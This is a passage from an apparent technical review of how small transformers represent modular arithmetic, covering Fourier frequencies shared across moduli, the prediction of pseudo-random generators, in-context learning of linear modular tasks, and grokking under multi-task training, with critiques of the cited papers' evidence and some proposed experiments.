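Kikuchi and colleagues do not examine any learned frequencies. In their experiments with the largest moduli, the input already represents numbers as points on two circles, moving 1/q and 1/(Kq) of a turn per step, and the network outputs points on the same circles. The experiments with learned number tokens would be more informative, but the paper reports only accuracy for them. It therefore shows that joint training helps without identifying the mechanism.

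Nesting is one possible explanation for the benefit, since every wave that works for q also works for Kq. Replacing Kq with Kq + 1 would test this. The number of wraps would hardly change, but the two moduli would be coprime. If the benefit remained, shared waves could not be its main cause.

### Predicting pseudo-random numbers with unknown moduli

A linear congruential generator produces a sequence of seemingly random numbers by repeating one step:

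xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in a sequence from the preceding ones. The test sequences always used values of a and c absent from training. The modulus stayed fixed in one setting, while in the other the network trained on many moduli and was tested on new ones.

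When the modulus was fixed at 2048 (2¹¹), one layer with a single attention head was enough. The network used the numbers' binary digits. In a sequence that visits all 2048 numbers, the lowest k digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps, so the lowest digit alternates. The attention head therefore looked back by the largest available power of two and copied the digits that had repeated. Accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on.

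Tao and colleagues examined the embedding using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction separated even numbers from odd ones, and the next two grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 4. These directions correspond to frequencies 1024 and 512 modulo 2048, which belong to the nested moduli 2 and 4 (own derivation). Networks that only add do not show this preference for factors of the modulus, but this task favours it because the low digits repeat after so few steps.

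Networks needed at least three layers to handle moduli they had not been trained on. Tao and colleagues analysed a four-layer network trained on 128 moduli, none larger than 2457, and tested it on 1800, 2048 and 2352. Its embedding arranged the numbers in a semicircle, and other directions in the embedding separated them by their remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. Tao and colleagues explain that the circle stays open because the number that should coincide with zero depends on the modulus and so isn't fixed in advance.

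The theory suggests this arrangement for a mixture of moduli (own derivation). Waves with periods 2 and 3 fit every modulus divisible by 2 or 3, respectively, so a shared embedding can use them often. A wave with a period in the hundreds fits few moduli, and an open arc isn't tied to any particular modulus.

The first layer then prepared remainders for several factors, with different attention heads specialising in different ones. To test their role, Tao and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with a constant average. They wrote each prediction as digits in the bases given by the prime factors of the modulus:

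| Test modulus | The head groups numbers by remainder modulo | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7² | 14 | Base-7 digits lost; base-2 and base-3 digits worse but above chance |
| 2048 = 2¹¹ | 4 | All digits lost |
| 1800 = 2³ × 3² × 5² | 3 | Base-3 digits much worse; base-2 and base-5 digits largely intact |

The clearest evidence that a network reuses factor-based parts across moduli comes from the three test moduli. None of them appeared in training, so the network must have learned these parts from other moduli and combined them.

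The network also has to infer which modulus is in use. One head in the first layer attended to the largest numbers seen so far, and its output was most similar to the embedding of the largest one. That number is a lower bound on the modulus and usually approaches it as the sequence grows. When Tao and colleagues gave the network a sequence with modulus 2048 but replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1024, the network often predicted numbers below 1024. Replacing the outputs of other heads never had this effect.

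Tao and colleagues argue that a network could correct an estimate slightly below the true modulus. In one example, the estimate was 2033 and the network was copying the five lowest binary digits, which suggests a modulus divisible by 32. The multiple of 32 closest to 2033 is 2048. They say that the detailed mechanism for the higher digits remains unclear.

These results may not carry over to prime moduli. Tao and colleagues tested only sequences that visit every residue, which requires a − 1 to be divisible by every prime factor of m. If m is prime, only a = 1 qualifies, and the generator just adds c at each step (own derivation). The three test moduli have many small factors. The analysis also shows how numbers group along principal components but doesn't measure the strength of each frequency, so it doesn't show how many waves the network used.

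In a larger experiment, a six-layer network trained on 32,768 moduli and predicted sequences with new moduli of up to 65,536. It received each number as two digits in a fixed base. The number of sequence elements it needed grew more slowly for powers of two in base 256 and for powers of three in base 243, so the encoding of numbers can favour some factors over others.

### Shared waves or an easier task?

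In a follow-up study, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on a harder type of generator, the permuted congruential generator, which scrambles the binary digits of each number before output. The moduli were all powers of two, so each smaller modulus divides the larger ones. With modulus 2¹⁸ alone, the loss stayed nearly flat for a long time. Adding sequences with modulus 2¹⁶ removed this delay. The added sequences improved accuracy at 2¹⁸ even when the network had not learned to predict them.

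With modulus 2²⁰, training from scratch failed within the 75,000-step limit. Mixing in sequences with modulus 2¹⁶ partly solved the problem, while mixing in 2¹⁸ helped little. Both smaller moduli divide 2²⁰, but 2¹⁸ shares four times as many waves with it as 2¹⁶ does. If shared waves caused the improvement, 2¹⁸ should have helped at least as much as 2¹⁶ (own derivation). The two also differ in difficulty, since 2¹⁶ is easier to learn than 2¹⁸.

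The same explanation could apply to the results of Kikuchi and colleagues, whose auxiliary modulus also makes the task easier because it produces fewer wraps. In both studies, the helpful modulus was easier than the target and also nested with it, and neither study included an easy modulus coprime to the target.

Part of the representation did transfer between moduli. The embeddings grouped numbers by how many zeros their binary form has and how those zeros are arranged. The same rules held at larger moduli, and starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus shortened the delay. These groups match the generator's scrambling step, which rotates the binary digits and combines them using exclusive or (XOR), a digit-by-digit addition modulo 2, rather than the waves of modular addition. The number of zeros is a simple sum of characters for XOR, one for each digit (own derivation). A standard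 Fourier transform over the residues would therefore be the wrong basis for finding sparsity here.

All these embeddings also rely on each symbol always standing for the same number. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this condition by changing the meaning of the symbols from one sequence to the next. The transformers still reached near-perfect accuracy and generalised to groups that were absent from training. They used symbolic rules, such as copying an answer already given for the same two symbols in reverse order, recognising the identity element, and ruling out answers that do not belong to the group. A network can therefore learn many moduli or groups together without producing waves.

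### Sudden jumps across related moduli

If a network learns reusable parts, then learning a new part should improve its accuracy on every modulus that contains it. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) report jumps of this kind in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*. They trained a four-layer encoder-decoder transformer to compute aᵇ mod c from a, b and c, with a and b up to a million and c from 1 to 100. The best model reached just over 80% accuracy on a test set with evenly distributed answers.

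Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, the multiples of 23 up to 100. Africa and colleagues saw similar joint increases for multiples of 31, 39 and 47.

The Chinese remainder theorem explains the jump at 23 well (own derivation). The three larger moduli are 23 multiplied by 2, 3 and 4. If the network could already handle these small factors, it only had to learn the part for 23 to solve all four moduli at once. For all four moduli, the powers of a base that shares no factor with the modulus repeat every 22 steps in the exponent b, or after a divisor of 22. The network can therefore also reuse what it learned about b for modulus 23. The same reasoning applies to the primes 31 and 47.

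The multiples of 39 are harder to explain because 39 is 3 × 13. A network that had learned the parts for 3 and 13 should solve 39 immediately, and a network that had just learned the part for 13 should also improve on 13, 26, 52, 65 and 91. Africa and colleagues mention only the multiples of 39. The network may have needed to learn how to combine the parts for 3 and 13 as a separate step.

The moduli learned earliest don't fit strict nesting either. Africa and colleagues list 1, 2, 4, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 18 as solved within the first 100 epochs. The answer modulo 15 determines the answers modulo 3 and 5, and the answer modulo 14 determines the answer modulo 7, but 3, 5 and 7 are not on the list. Evidently a network can have the information needed for a smaller modulus and still not use it when that modulus is in the input.

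Africa and colleagues looked for matching structure in the embeddings before and after the jump. They coloured the numbers by several properties, including whether they were multiples of 23, and found no clear groups. But they plotted only the two or three strongest principal components, which could easily miss a wave for one of many moduli. The network reads numbers in base 1000, so its embedding contains up to 1000 number tokens. A more direct test would measure the strength of the waves at j/23 of a turn per token before and after epoch 1725 (own derivation). The paper mentions a single random seed, so it's unclear whether the same moduli jump together in other runs.

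In Nguyen's preliminary results for exponentiation modulo 41 alone, a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy. Its mechanism is still unknown, so there is no single-modulus solution to compare with the joint one.

### A fixed embedding with one block for each prime

Instead of waiting for a network to discover reusable parts, one can build them into its input. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, encode an integer a using a separate pair of values for each prime p and each depth d:

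( cos(2πa/pᵈ⁺¹), sin(2πa/pᵈ⁺¹) )

Depth 0 gives a wave of period p, depth 1 a wave of period p², and so on. The embedding covers the 16 primes from 3 to 59 at six depths each, which takes 192 dimensions, and training does not change it. It omits the prime 2 because a sine wave of period 2 is zero at every integer. Hwang and colleagues prefer primes to the powers of 10 used as periods in an earlier design, because a period of 10 mixes the factors 2 and 5.

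Adding 1 to a number rotates each pair by its own angle. Hwang and colleagues also prove that a linear map that respects all these rotations can't carry information from one pair to another, so it must treat every prime and every depth separately. The theorem doesn't cover the whole network, which contains nonlinear layers. They also leave open why training should find a solution that respects the rotations.

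In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a small encoder processed the block for each prime, and a classifier combined the results. They then deleted one prime's block at a time from the trained networks. When the task was addition modulo a single prime and the embedding included at least ten primes, deleting that prime's block lowered accuracy by 82 to 92 percentage points. Deleting any other block lowered it by 3 to 9 points on average. They also trained networks on ten composite moduli from 15 to 385. Deleting the block for a prime factor of the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 points, while deleting the block for any other prime had an effect indistinguishable from zero in 77% of configurations.

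The embedding makes this outcome likely. Only the block for 7 contains waves whose period is 7, so a network that adds modulo 21 is unlikely to rely on other blocks for them. As a control, Hwang and colleagues shuffled the same waves among the blocks. Deleting a block then lowered accuracy by 10 to 55 points if it was the block assigned to the task's prime, and by 14 to 46 points otherwise. But shuffling scatters the useful waves, so the damage should spread whether or not the theorem describes the trained network (own derivation).

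Hwang and colleagues trained a separate network for each modulus, with a single random seed, so their results aren't evidence about joint training. Their design would suit a joint experiment, in which one network could learn addition modulo 15, 21 and 35 with a token for the modulus. If the network used the same parts for moduli with a common factor, deleting the block for 7 would harm addition modulo 21 and 35 but not modulo 15.

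### The missing experiment on prime moduli

Nobody appears to have published the Fourier spectra of a small network trained on several prime moduli. In the closest work, Tao and colleagues trained a network that learned 128 moduli, but they analysed it through principal components. Nguyen studied transformers on ten primes, but apparently trained a separate network for each.

A suitable experiment could use the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues with an extra token for the modulus. It should compare a pair in which one modulus divides the other, such as 53 and 106, with a coprime pair of similar size, such as 53 and 101. Matched networks, each trained on a single modulus, would serve as controls.

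The single-task counts of three or four key frequencies at p = 53 and four or five at p = 109 allow rough predictions (own derivation):

| Pair | Waves in common | Expected total with as much sharing as possible | Expected total without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 and 106 | All 26 waves for 53 | 4–5 | 7–9 |
| 53 and 101 | None | 7–9 | 7–9 |

For the nested pair, the lower total consists of a set of waves that works for 53 plus one wave that separates even numbers from odd ones. That extra wave is enough to separate c from c + 53, the only answers modulo 106 that the waves for 53 do not separate. Because results vary between seeds, the experiment would need perhaps 20 runs per condition.

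Frequencies in the shared embedding are easy to miscount. Both tasks use the tokens from 0 to 52, but a wave for modulus 101 does not complete a whole number of turns over 53 tokens. In a Fourier transform over those tokens, the wave at 20/101 would put about 40% of its energy at frequency 10 and another 40% at frequency 11, so it could be mistaken for two key frequencies of modulus 53. Measuring the logits for each modulus separately avoids this problem.

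Deleting individual frequencies would then show whether the tasks share them. In the nested pair, deleting a shared even frequency modulo 106 should reduce accuracy on both tasks, while deleting an odd one should affect only the larger modulus. In the coprime pair, most deletions should reduce accuracy on only one task. If nearly every deletion reduced accuracy on both, the network might be storing the ordinary size of the numbers and subtracting the modulus afterwards. In that case, training on a third modulus should add few new frequencies.

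## Do hundreds of related tasks produce one shared mechanism?

A network that learns two or three operations can store a separate solution for each. With hundreds of tasks, a shared mechanism becomes more attractive. The best-studied family consists of the linear functions

z = (ax + by) mod p

where x and y are the inputs, and the coefficients a and b define the task. Addition and subtraction both belong to this family, which has p² tasks in all.

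### Which frequencies the family needs

A wave of frequency k in the answer is a product of one wave in each input:

e^(2πik(ax+by)/p) = e^(2πi(ak)x/p) · e^(2πi(bk)y/p)

This is why the explicit solution for such functions gives each neuron frequency ak for x and bk for y. For 2x + y with p = 97 and k = 5, the frequencies are 10 for x and 5 for y. If x = 30 and y = 50, the two waves complete 300/97 and 250/97 turns, which add up to 550/97, or five full turns plus 0.67 of a turn. The correct answer is 110 − 97 = 13, and a wave of frequency 5 also reaches 0.67 of a turn at 13.

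For this task alone, five output frequencies require at most ten frequencies in the embedding. Further coefficients add more (own derivation). For output frequency 5, coefficients 4, 8 and 16 require frequencies 20, 40 and 80, and frequency 80 is frequency 17 in reverse. Continued doubling passes through 24 of the 48 frequencies before it returns to 5. If the tasks include every non-zero coefficient, a single output frequency requires all 48.

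A set of frequencies can serve as both inputs and outputs for a whole family only if it is closed, meaning that multiplying a member by any of the coefficients gives another member. Some large families have small closed sets (own derivation). Modulo 97, the first six powers of 6 are 1, 6, 36, 22, 35 and 16, and the next is −1. These six numbers and their negatives give 12 coefficients and hence 144 tasks, which can all use the same six numbers as frequencies. With equal weights, the right answer scores 6 and no other answer scores more than 2.7. The number of frequencies a family needs therefore depends on how its coefficients are related, as well as on how many tasks it contains.

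Composite moduli, unlike prime ones, have small sets of frequencies that are closed under multiplication by every coefficient. If a wave repeats every d steps, where d is a factor of the modulus, multiplying its frequency by a whole number gives a wave that also repeats every d steps (own derivation). Modulo 2048, multiplying frequency 512 or 1024 by any whole number gives one of these two frequencies or the constant wave. The leading directions that Tao and colleagues found in their embedding correspond to exactly these frequencies.

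### Two ways to avoid the extra frequencies

Storing every frequency takes fairly few dimensions. For p = 29, there are only 14 frequencies, which take up 28 dimensions. It is harder to select the right input frequency for a coefficient that changes from one task to the next. A representation based on discrete logarithms avoids this step. A non-zero coefficient shifts a multiplicative wave by a fixed angle but leaves its frequency unchanged, so a few multiplicative frequencies can handle every such coefficient (own derivation). However, the network still has to add ax and by, and addition has no simple form in this basis. The network also has to select frequencies again if the coefficients become exponents. In the explicit solution for xᵃyᵇ in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, output frequency k requires input frequencies ak and bk in the discrete logarithms.

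If the input includes solved examples, the network can also combine them without working out a and b. Suppose p = 29 and the hidden task is 6x + 6y. One example shows that (3, 5) gives 19. The pair (6, 10) is twice (3, 5), so its answer is 38 − 29 = 9. If another example shows that (1, 0) gives 6, then (4, 5), the sum of the two pairs, must give 19 + 6 = 25.

### Training on some tasks and testing on others

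In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers can learn such a general method. They used p = 29, which gives 841 tasks with 841 input pairs each. Each training sequence contained 32 examples of one task, written as x, y and z, and the network had to predict every z. It never received a or b, so it had to infer the task from the earlier examples, an ability called in-context learning.

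The researchers held back some tasks and some input pairs to test whether a network had only memorised its training data or could also handle new pairs, new tasks, or both. Training worked only when every batch included each training task equally often, with the same input pairs in the same positions. Otherwise, the loss typically stalled at about 3.0, not far below the 3.37 that guessing gives.

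The number of training tasks largely determined whether a network could solve new ones. Six-layer networks began to do so with 256 training tasks, about 30% of the family, but needed more tasks for p = 37 and p = 47. As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell. He et al. infer that the network stops choosing from a list of memorised tasks and starts working out the task from the examples. Tao and Barkeshli saw a similar trade-off with pseudo-random generators. As the number of training generators grew, accuracy early in the training sequences fell while accuracy later in the test sequences improved.

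The results also depended on depth:

| Layers | New tasks after training on 256 tasks | New tasks after training on 512 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails | Solves part of them |
| 4 | Succeeds with enough examples | Nearly perfect with about ten examples |
| 6 | Succeeds at first, then loses the ability | Succeeds and keeps the ability |

He et al. conclude that two layers are the minimum, but they report results only for two, four and six layers. Their maps of success and failure use the best of three random seeds and early stopping, so they show what each network can achieve, not how reliably it does so.

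### Why the ability can disappear

In the six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued. According to the paper's main text, this decline does not occur in shallower networks, but curves in the appendix show that it sometimes occurs in four-layer networks. The decline disappears with more tasks or more input pairs per task.

He and colleagues suggest that a memorising mechanism and a general one compete, and that a large network has enough capacity for memorisation to eventually take over. Experiments on other kinds of tasks show the same dependence on task count. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks trained on few tasks memorised immediately, those trained on a moderate number generalised only temporarily, and those trained on many often kept generalising. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context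 Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes such changes to a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve competition. In this account, training always moves towards the memorising solution, but a partly trained network implements a simplified version of it that approximates the general solution. If this also holds for modular arithmetic, the general method would be a stage on the way to memorisation. Tracking the internal structures of one network as its accuracy rises and falls could help decide between the explanations, but He et al. compared networks trained on different numbers of tasks.

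### Matching one example or combining several

He and colleagues identified two methods in the networks' answers. In Ratio Matching, the network finds an example whose inputs are a multiple of the new ones:

(x, y) = c(xᵢ, yᵢ), so z = czᵢ

In Modular Regression, it combines several examples:

(x, y) = c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) + …, so z = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

With one example, both the two-layer and four-layer networks correctly answered the inputs that Ratio Matching can solve. With about ten examples, the four-layer network had switched to Modular Regression and was nearly perfect, while the two-layer network still relied mainly on Ratio Matching.

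Ratio Matching is limited by how many ratios the examples cover (own derivation). For p = 29, non-zero input pairs have 30 possible ratios, including x = 0. Ten random examples therefore cover about 29% of new inputs, and 31 examples cover about 65%. Modular Regression can answer every input from just two examples with different ratios. The four-layer network thus exceeded the limit of Ratio Matching but was less efficient than Modular Regression.

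He et al. also tested the networks on prompts containing deliberately wrong answers. The four-layer network was unaffected by a single wrong answer in a long prompt and still performed well when about 40% were wrong, but such errors easily disrupted the two-layer network. The researchers suggest that the deeper network takes a weighted average over its examples.

The two methods would explain this difference (own derivation). With 31 examples, about one on average has the same ratio as the new input, so corrupting it leaves Ratio Matching with no other example to use. The same prompt contains 465 pairs of examples. If 40% of the answers are wrong, about 36% of the pairs are still fully correct and give the same answer, while the errors from the rest are spread over the other 28 answers.

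### Circles of logarithms

The networks' internal structure suggests that they use discrete logarithms. In the two-layer network, one attention head in the first layer combined information within each example. He and colleagues plotted its output for all 841 pairs (x, y) along the two directions in which it varied most. When they labelled the numbers by discrete logarithm, the points formed a circle of smaller circles. The logarithm of x determined the position on the large circle, and zero, which has no logarithm, lay at the centre.

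This pattern matches the logarithmic alternative well. One wave in log x and a weaker one in log y, both of period 28, would produce it (own derivation). The pattern stayed the same across tasks, as it should if coefficients change only the angles. A head in the second layer, which compared the current example with earlier ones, formed circles that depended on the task. These patterns were less regular in networks that were trained on fewer tasks and could not solve new tasks.

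The two-layer network's embedding separated even logarithms from odd ones and arranged each group in a circle. He et al. say they do not know why the network needs this split. The split corresponds to the multiplicative character with j = 14, which is +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones. Neighbours on a circle of 28 logarithms have opposite signs, so adding this character at equal strength raises the right answer's lead over its closest rival from 0.025 to 0.099 and takes only one extra dimension (own derivation). Nguyen's transformer, trained on multiplication mod 113, used the same kind of character, since one of its four key frequencies was 56, half of 112.

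The four-layer network had no such pattern in its embedding, but a similar circle of circles appeared in an attention head in the second layer. Later layers can thus construct the logarithmic waves, and analyzing only the embedding would miss them.

The feed-forward layers appear to do the multiplication and division. He et al. compared each layer's output vectors for different input pairs. In the first layer of the two-layer network and the third layer of the four-layer network, pairs with the same ratio y/x had similar vectors. Taking logarithms turns this division into subtraction.

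The last layer of the four-layer network behaved differently depending on the number of examples in the prompt. With two examples, it produced nearly the same vector for every input unless the ratio matched one of the examples. With more examples, it produced similar vectors for inputs with the same answer, as Modular Regression should.

The researchers looked in the feed-forward layers for signals like those in networks trained only on modular addition, but found no clear sign of how the network performs the addition. In principle, Modular Regression needs just a few additive frequencies (own derivation). Once the network has computed the products c₁z₁ and c₂z₂, it adds them with coefficients of 1, whatever the task. Finding c₁ and c₂ also requires only products, their differences and a division. The network therefore doesn't need every frequency, but it has to convert each product from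 multiplicative waves to additive ones.

### A shared procedure, with sparsity still unmeasured

Follow-up work has reproduced the effect of task number but has not examined the frequencies. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer transformers on between 32 and 512 tasks, with four seeds per setting. Networks trained on at least 256 tasks solved new tasks well when the input pairs had appeared in training. When the input pairs were also new, only networks trained on the most tasks succeeded, and the result depended on the share of pairs used in training. Uncertainty about the networks' parameters fell sharply around the same threshold. Measuring this uncertainty does not require the correct answers, so it could help detect when a shared method appears.

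The closest evidence on frequencies comes from generators of the form ax + c. In the one-layer network of Tao and colleagues, trained with modulus 2048, each hidden neuron responded periodically to the number the network was about to predict. The neurons had different periods, and their responses reinforced each other at the right answer. The network could therefore use additive waves for multipliers absent from training. But 2048 has many factors, which give closed sets that do not exist for p = 29.

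For a prime modulus, the evidence suggests that tasks share a procedure rather than a set of additive frequencies. Networks solve tasks absent from training, and the same networks apply different methods to prompts of different lengths. The procedure appears to use a common set of multiplicative waves. We don't know whether that set is sparse, because nobody appears to have published a Fourier spectrum for this family of tasks in either the additive or the multiplicative basis. In the two-layer network, the two strongest directions account for about 40% of the variance in the first-layer head's output, and the four strongest for about 60%. This suggests that the variance is somewhat concentrated, though about 40% of it lies in other directions.

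The evidence for the procedure is also mostly observational. He and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt, but they did not remove the heads with circular patterns to see whether performance fell. Todd and colleagues did intervene on individual heads, in networks where the symbols had no fixed meaning. When they transferred one head's output from a prompt that contained the answer to one that did not, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. Their network was much better at copying an answer than at chaining several facts together, which it did correctly only about 60% of the time. The two-layer network had a similar difficulty with combining examples.

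Counting the frequencies in the embeddings of two networks could test whether they use additive waves or discrete logarithms (own derivation). At p = 97, with tokens for the coefficients, one network would learn the 144 tasks built from powers of 6, and the other would learn 144 tasks built from 12 unrelated coefficients. If the networks use additive waves, the first needs as few as six frequencies in its embedding, while the second needs nearly 40 to support six randomly chosen output frequencies. If they use discrete logarithms, the number of frequencies should depend little on how the coefficients are related.

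## How do jointly trained tasks occupy the same weights?

Counting frequencies doesn't show how several tasks fit into one set of weights, or how they affect each other during training. Two papers address these questions by following the weights from start to finish. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication mod 97, and on these two tasks together with a² + b². Each task had its own head on a shared body, and the input contained only a and b. Half of the pairs were used for training, and Xu ran three random seeds at each of six strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 1. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, repeated the three-task design in networks of up to 2.2 million parameters. (The date appears to be a misprint, since the paper cites work from February 2026.)

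Networks without weight decay never grokked. At every other setting, they learned all their tasks.

### The order in which tasks grok

Joint training took much longer than training on one task. These are the steps at which test accuracy reached 90% with a weight decay of 1:

| Trained on | Addition | Multiplication | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 2,500–3,100 | 2,600–3,000 | 2,000–2,500 |
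| Addition and multiplication | 13,333 on average | 13,133 on average | – |
| All three | 13,900–30,500 | 12,300–17,900 | 13,000–24,800 |

Xu reports that multiplication consistently groks before addition, and that with three tasks the order is multiplication, a² + b², addition. The figures support only part of this:

| Weight decay | Two tasks: average lead of multiplication over addition | Three tasks: order in the three runs |
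|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 steps | Multiplication, a² + b², addition in all three |
| 0.5 | 67 steps | The same order once, and with one tie in each of the other two |
| 0.3 | 200 steps | Multiplication, addition, a² + b² twice; a three-way tie once |
| 0.2 | 100 steps | Multiplication, a² + b², addition twice; multiplication and addition tied for first once |
| 0.1 | −866 steps | Multiplication, addition, a² + b² twice; a² + b², addition, multiplication once |

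The lead in two-task networks is about as small as Xu's method can detect. Xu saved checkpoints every 100 or 200 steps, and the reported times are multiples of 100, so an average lead of 67 steps is a total of 200 steps over three runs, or two evaluations. At a weight decay of 0.1, addition led by an average of 866 steps. The paper's text mentions only one run in which addition came first, by 100 steps, and that run alone can't produce such an average.

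With three tasks, the full order appears without ties in only 6 of the 15 runs. Multiplication's lead is more robust, since it finished first or tied for first in 14 of them. At a weight decay of 1, it led addition by 12,600, 3,300 and 1,600 steps. The size of this lead is uncertain, because when Xu retrained the network with the largest lead, using the same seed and settings, addition grokked at step 25,600 instead of 30,500.

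According to Xu, multiplication comes first because it is nonlinear, and a² + b² follows because it shares multiplicative structure. The single-task times don't fit this well, because a² + b² was the fastest of the three when trained alone and multiplication was no faster than addition. Multiplication has no algebraic advantage either, because a² + b² is ordinary addition once the inputs are relabelled by their squares. The third task did delay addition more than multiplication. At a weight decay of 1, it added an average of about 7,800 steps for addition and 2,200 for multiplication. Training with a different third task would show whether a² + b² is responsible.

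### Why multiplication was slower in another experiment

In the three-task mixture of Furuta and colleagues, multiplication was the slowest task. Their set-up differs from Xu's in many ways:

| | Furuta and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
| Output weights | Shared, with an operator token in the input | A separate head for each task |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size | No | Yes |
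| Share of pairs in training | Over 30% needed to grok all three | 50% |
| Pairs per training step | All | 512 |
| Third task | Subtraction | a² + b² |

Separate heads seem a natural explanation because they remove one place where tasks can interfere. When tasks share output weights, the same 97 output vectors have to work for both additive and multiplicative waves.

But a small informal experiment suggests that shared output weights don't necessarily make multiplicative tasks slow. Yudin (2026), in *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on division, addition, the larger of two numbers, and parity (whether a + b is even or odd). The modulus was 149, and all four tasks shared one output layer. In all five seeds, the network reached at least 98% accuracy on every task. It learned the maximum first, at about step 250, followed by parity at 2,800,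 division at 4,200 and addition at 5,300. Division, which uses the same discrete logarithms as multiplication but subtracts them instead of adding them, therefore grokked before addition.

Depth is one remaining possible explanation. Yudin's network had two layers, like Xu's, and a second layer can use waves that the embedding lacks. Yudin saw the circle for addition in the embedding, but the circle for division only after the first attention step. Adding a second layer to the network of Furuta and colleagues, with nothing else changed, could test this explanation.

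### Do the tasks pull the weights in different directions?

The gradient of a task's loss is the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights roughly the opposite way. If the gradients of two tasks have a cosine similarity near 1, the same update helps both, but if the similarity is negative, a step that helps one task harms the other.

In the two-task networks with a weight decay of 1, Xu found similarities of 0.24 to 0.38 between addition and multiplication. Sampling noise lowers these values, since even two batches of the same task reached only 0.77 to 0.84. Correcting for this noise gives a similarity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 (own derivation), so the tasks helped each other to some extent at this setting.

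At a weight decay of 0.5, the similarities ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. Xu suggests that the tasks compete for capacity when the network is about to grok. This is possible, but Xu notes elsewhere that the networks with a decay of 0.5 were in the middle of the transition when analyzed, so they differed from the others in stage of training as well as in weight decay. Measuring the similarity at matched points before, during and after grokking would separate the effects of weight decay and training stage.

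Xu also compared the weights of the task heads, found cosine similarities close to zero, and interpreted this as a sign that the tasks read from separate directions. In the three-task network, the similarities stayed between −0.01 and 0.008. Two random matrices with 128 × 97 entries typically have a similarity of about ±0.009 (own derivation), so unrelated matrices would give values like these.

Similarities would be near zero even if the heads read from exactly the same directions (own derivation). Suppose the addition head and the multiplication head both read from the same plane of the body's output. The addition head places the answers around a circle by size, and the multiplication head by discrete logarithm. The cosine similarity between the heads is then a Gauss sum divided by about 97, which is at most √97/97, or roughly 0.10. Riemenschneider and Frank's two-language networks showed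 the same effect.

High dimensions also make another of Xu's results less informative. Xu compared the outcomes of applying two updates in opposite orders and found that the difference was almost exactly orthogonal to the main directions of training. But a random vector in a space of more than 100,000 dimensions is also almost exactly orthogonal to any ten given directions (own derivation).

The size of the order effect rose before grokking in all 42 cases that Xu examined, at about the same time for every task in a network. Xu puts the probability of this happening in all 27 three-task cases at 2⁻²⁷ if the timing were random. These cases come from only nine networks with three tasks each, so 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, is a fairer figure (own derivation). The effect appears to be an early sign of change in the shared body, not in the part that serves a particular task.

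Deleting weight directions tests separation more directly. Xu's second paper finds the ten directions in which a task's gradients vary most, then removes them from the final weights. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than one point. On an index where 1 means only the targeted task loses accuracy, the average was above 0.96 in every setting.

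The separate heads probably account for some of this selectivity (own derivation). Each task's loss doesn't depend on the other task's head, so changing the addition head can harm only addition. The index was lower in the shared layers, between 0.65 and 0.88, but it still suggests considerable separation there. This is the best evidence in either paper that the tasks use partly different directions. It is compatible with the entangled spectra of Dalal and colleagues because those concern individual embedding dimensions.

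### A path with few directions

A training run traces a path through weight space. To describe its shape, Xu saved the weights at intervals, subtracted the initial weights from each copy, and found the directions in which these differences were largest. These are the principal components of the trajectory. Xu then rebuilt the final network from the first k of them:

θₖ = θ₀ + (v₁ · Δθ) v₁ + … + (vₖ · Δθ) vₖ

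Here θ₀ stands for the initial weights, Δθ for the total change during training, and v₁, …, vₖ for the directions.

Networks with more than 300,000 parameters needed an average of only five to eight directions to exceed 90% accuracy on every task when trained on two tasks, and four to six when trained on three. In Xu's second paper, two to six directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy, even in the largest network. Xu concludes that several algorithms overlap in a small subspace and calls this superposition in parameter space. The term here refers to directions of change in the weights, not to features in the activations. Xu uses it inconsistently, writing in a later passage that the tasks coexist through "geometric separation rather than superposition".

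The small number of directions is weak evidence about the complexity of what the network has learned (own derivation). Any network, however complicated, can be rebuilt from a single direction, the straight line from its initial weights to its final ones. The count measures how well the main directions of the training path approximate its end point, so it can't be compared with the number of frequencies or algorithms. This also makes it less puzzling that three-task networks needed fewer directions than two-task networks at four of the five settings.

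Xu describes a sharp threshold, with accuracy near chance below it. The detailed results for the three-task network with seed 42 and a weight decay of 1 are less tidy:

| Directions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.4% | 5.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 96.5% |
| Multiplication | 36.7% | 8.2% | 89.2% | 76.2% | 99.9% |
| a² + b² | 47.5% | 7.5% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 99.3% |

Chance accuracy is about 1%. Even the first direction, which according to Xu contributes nothing to generalisation, gives an accuracy of up to 47.5%. With weaker weight decay, accuracy recovers more gradually. In the two-task network with a weight decay of 0.1, it rises from about 10% to just over 90% across nine directions.

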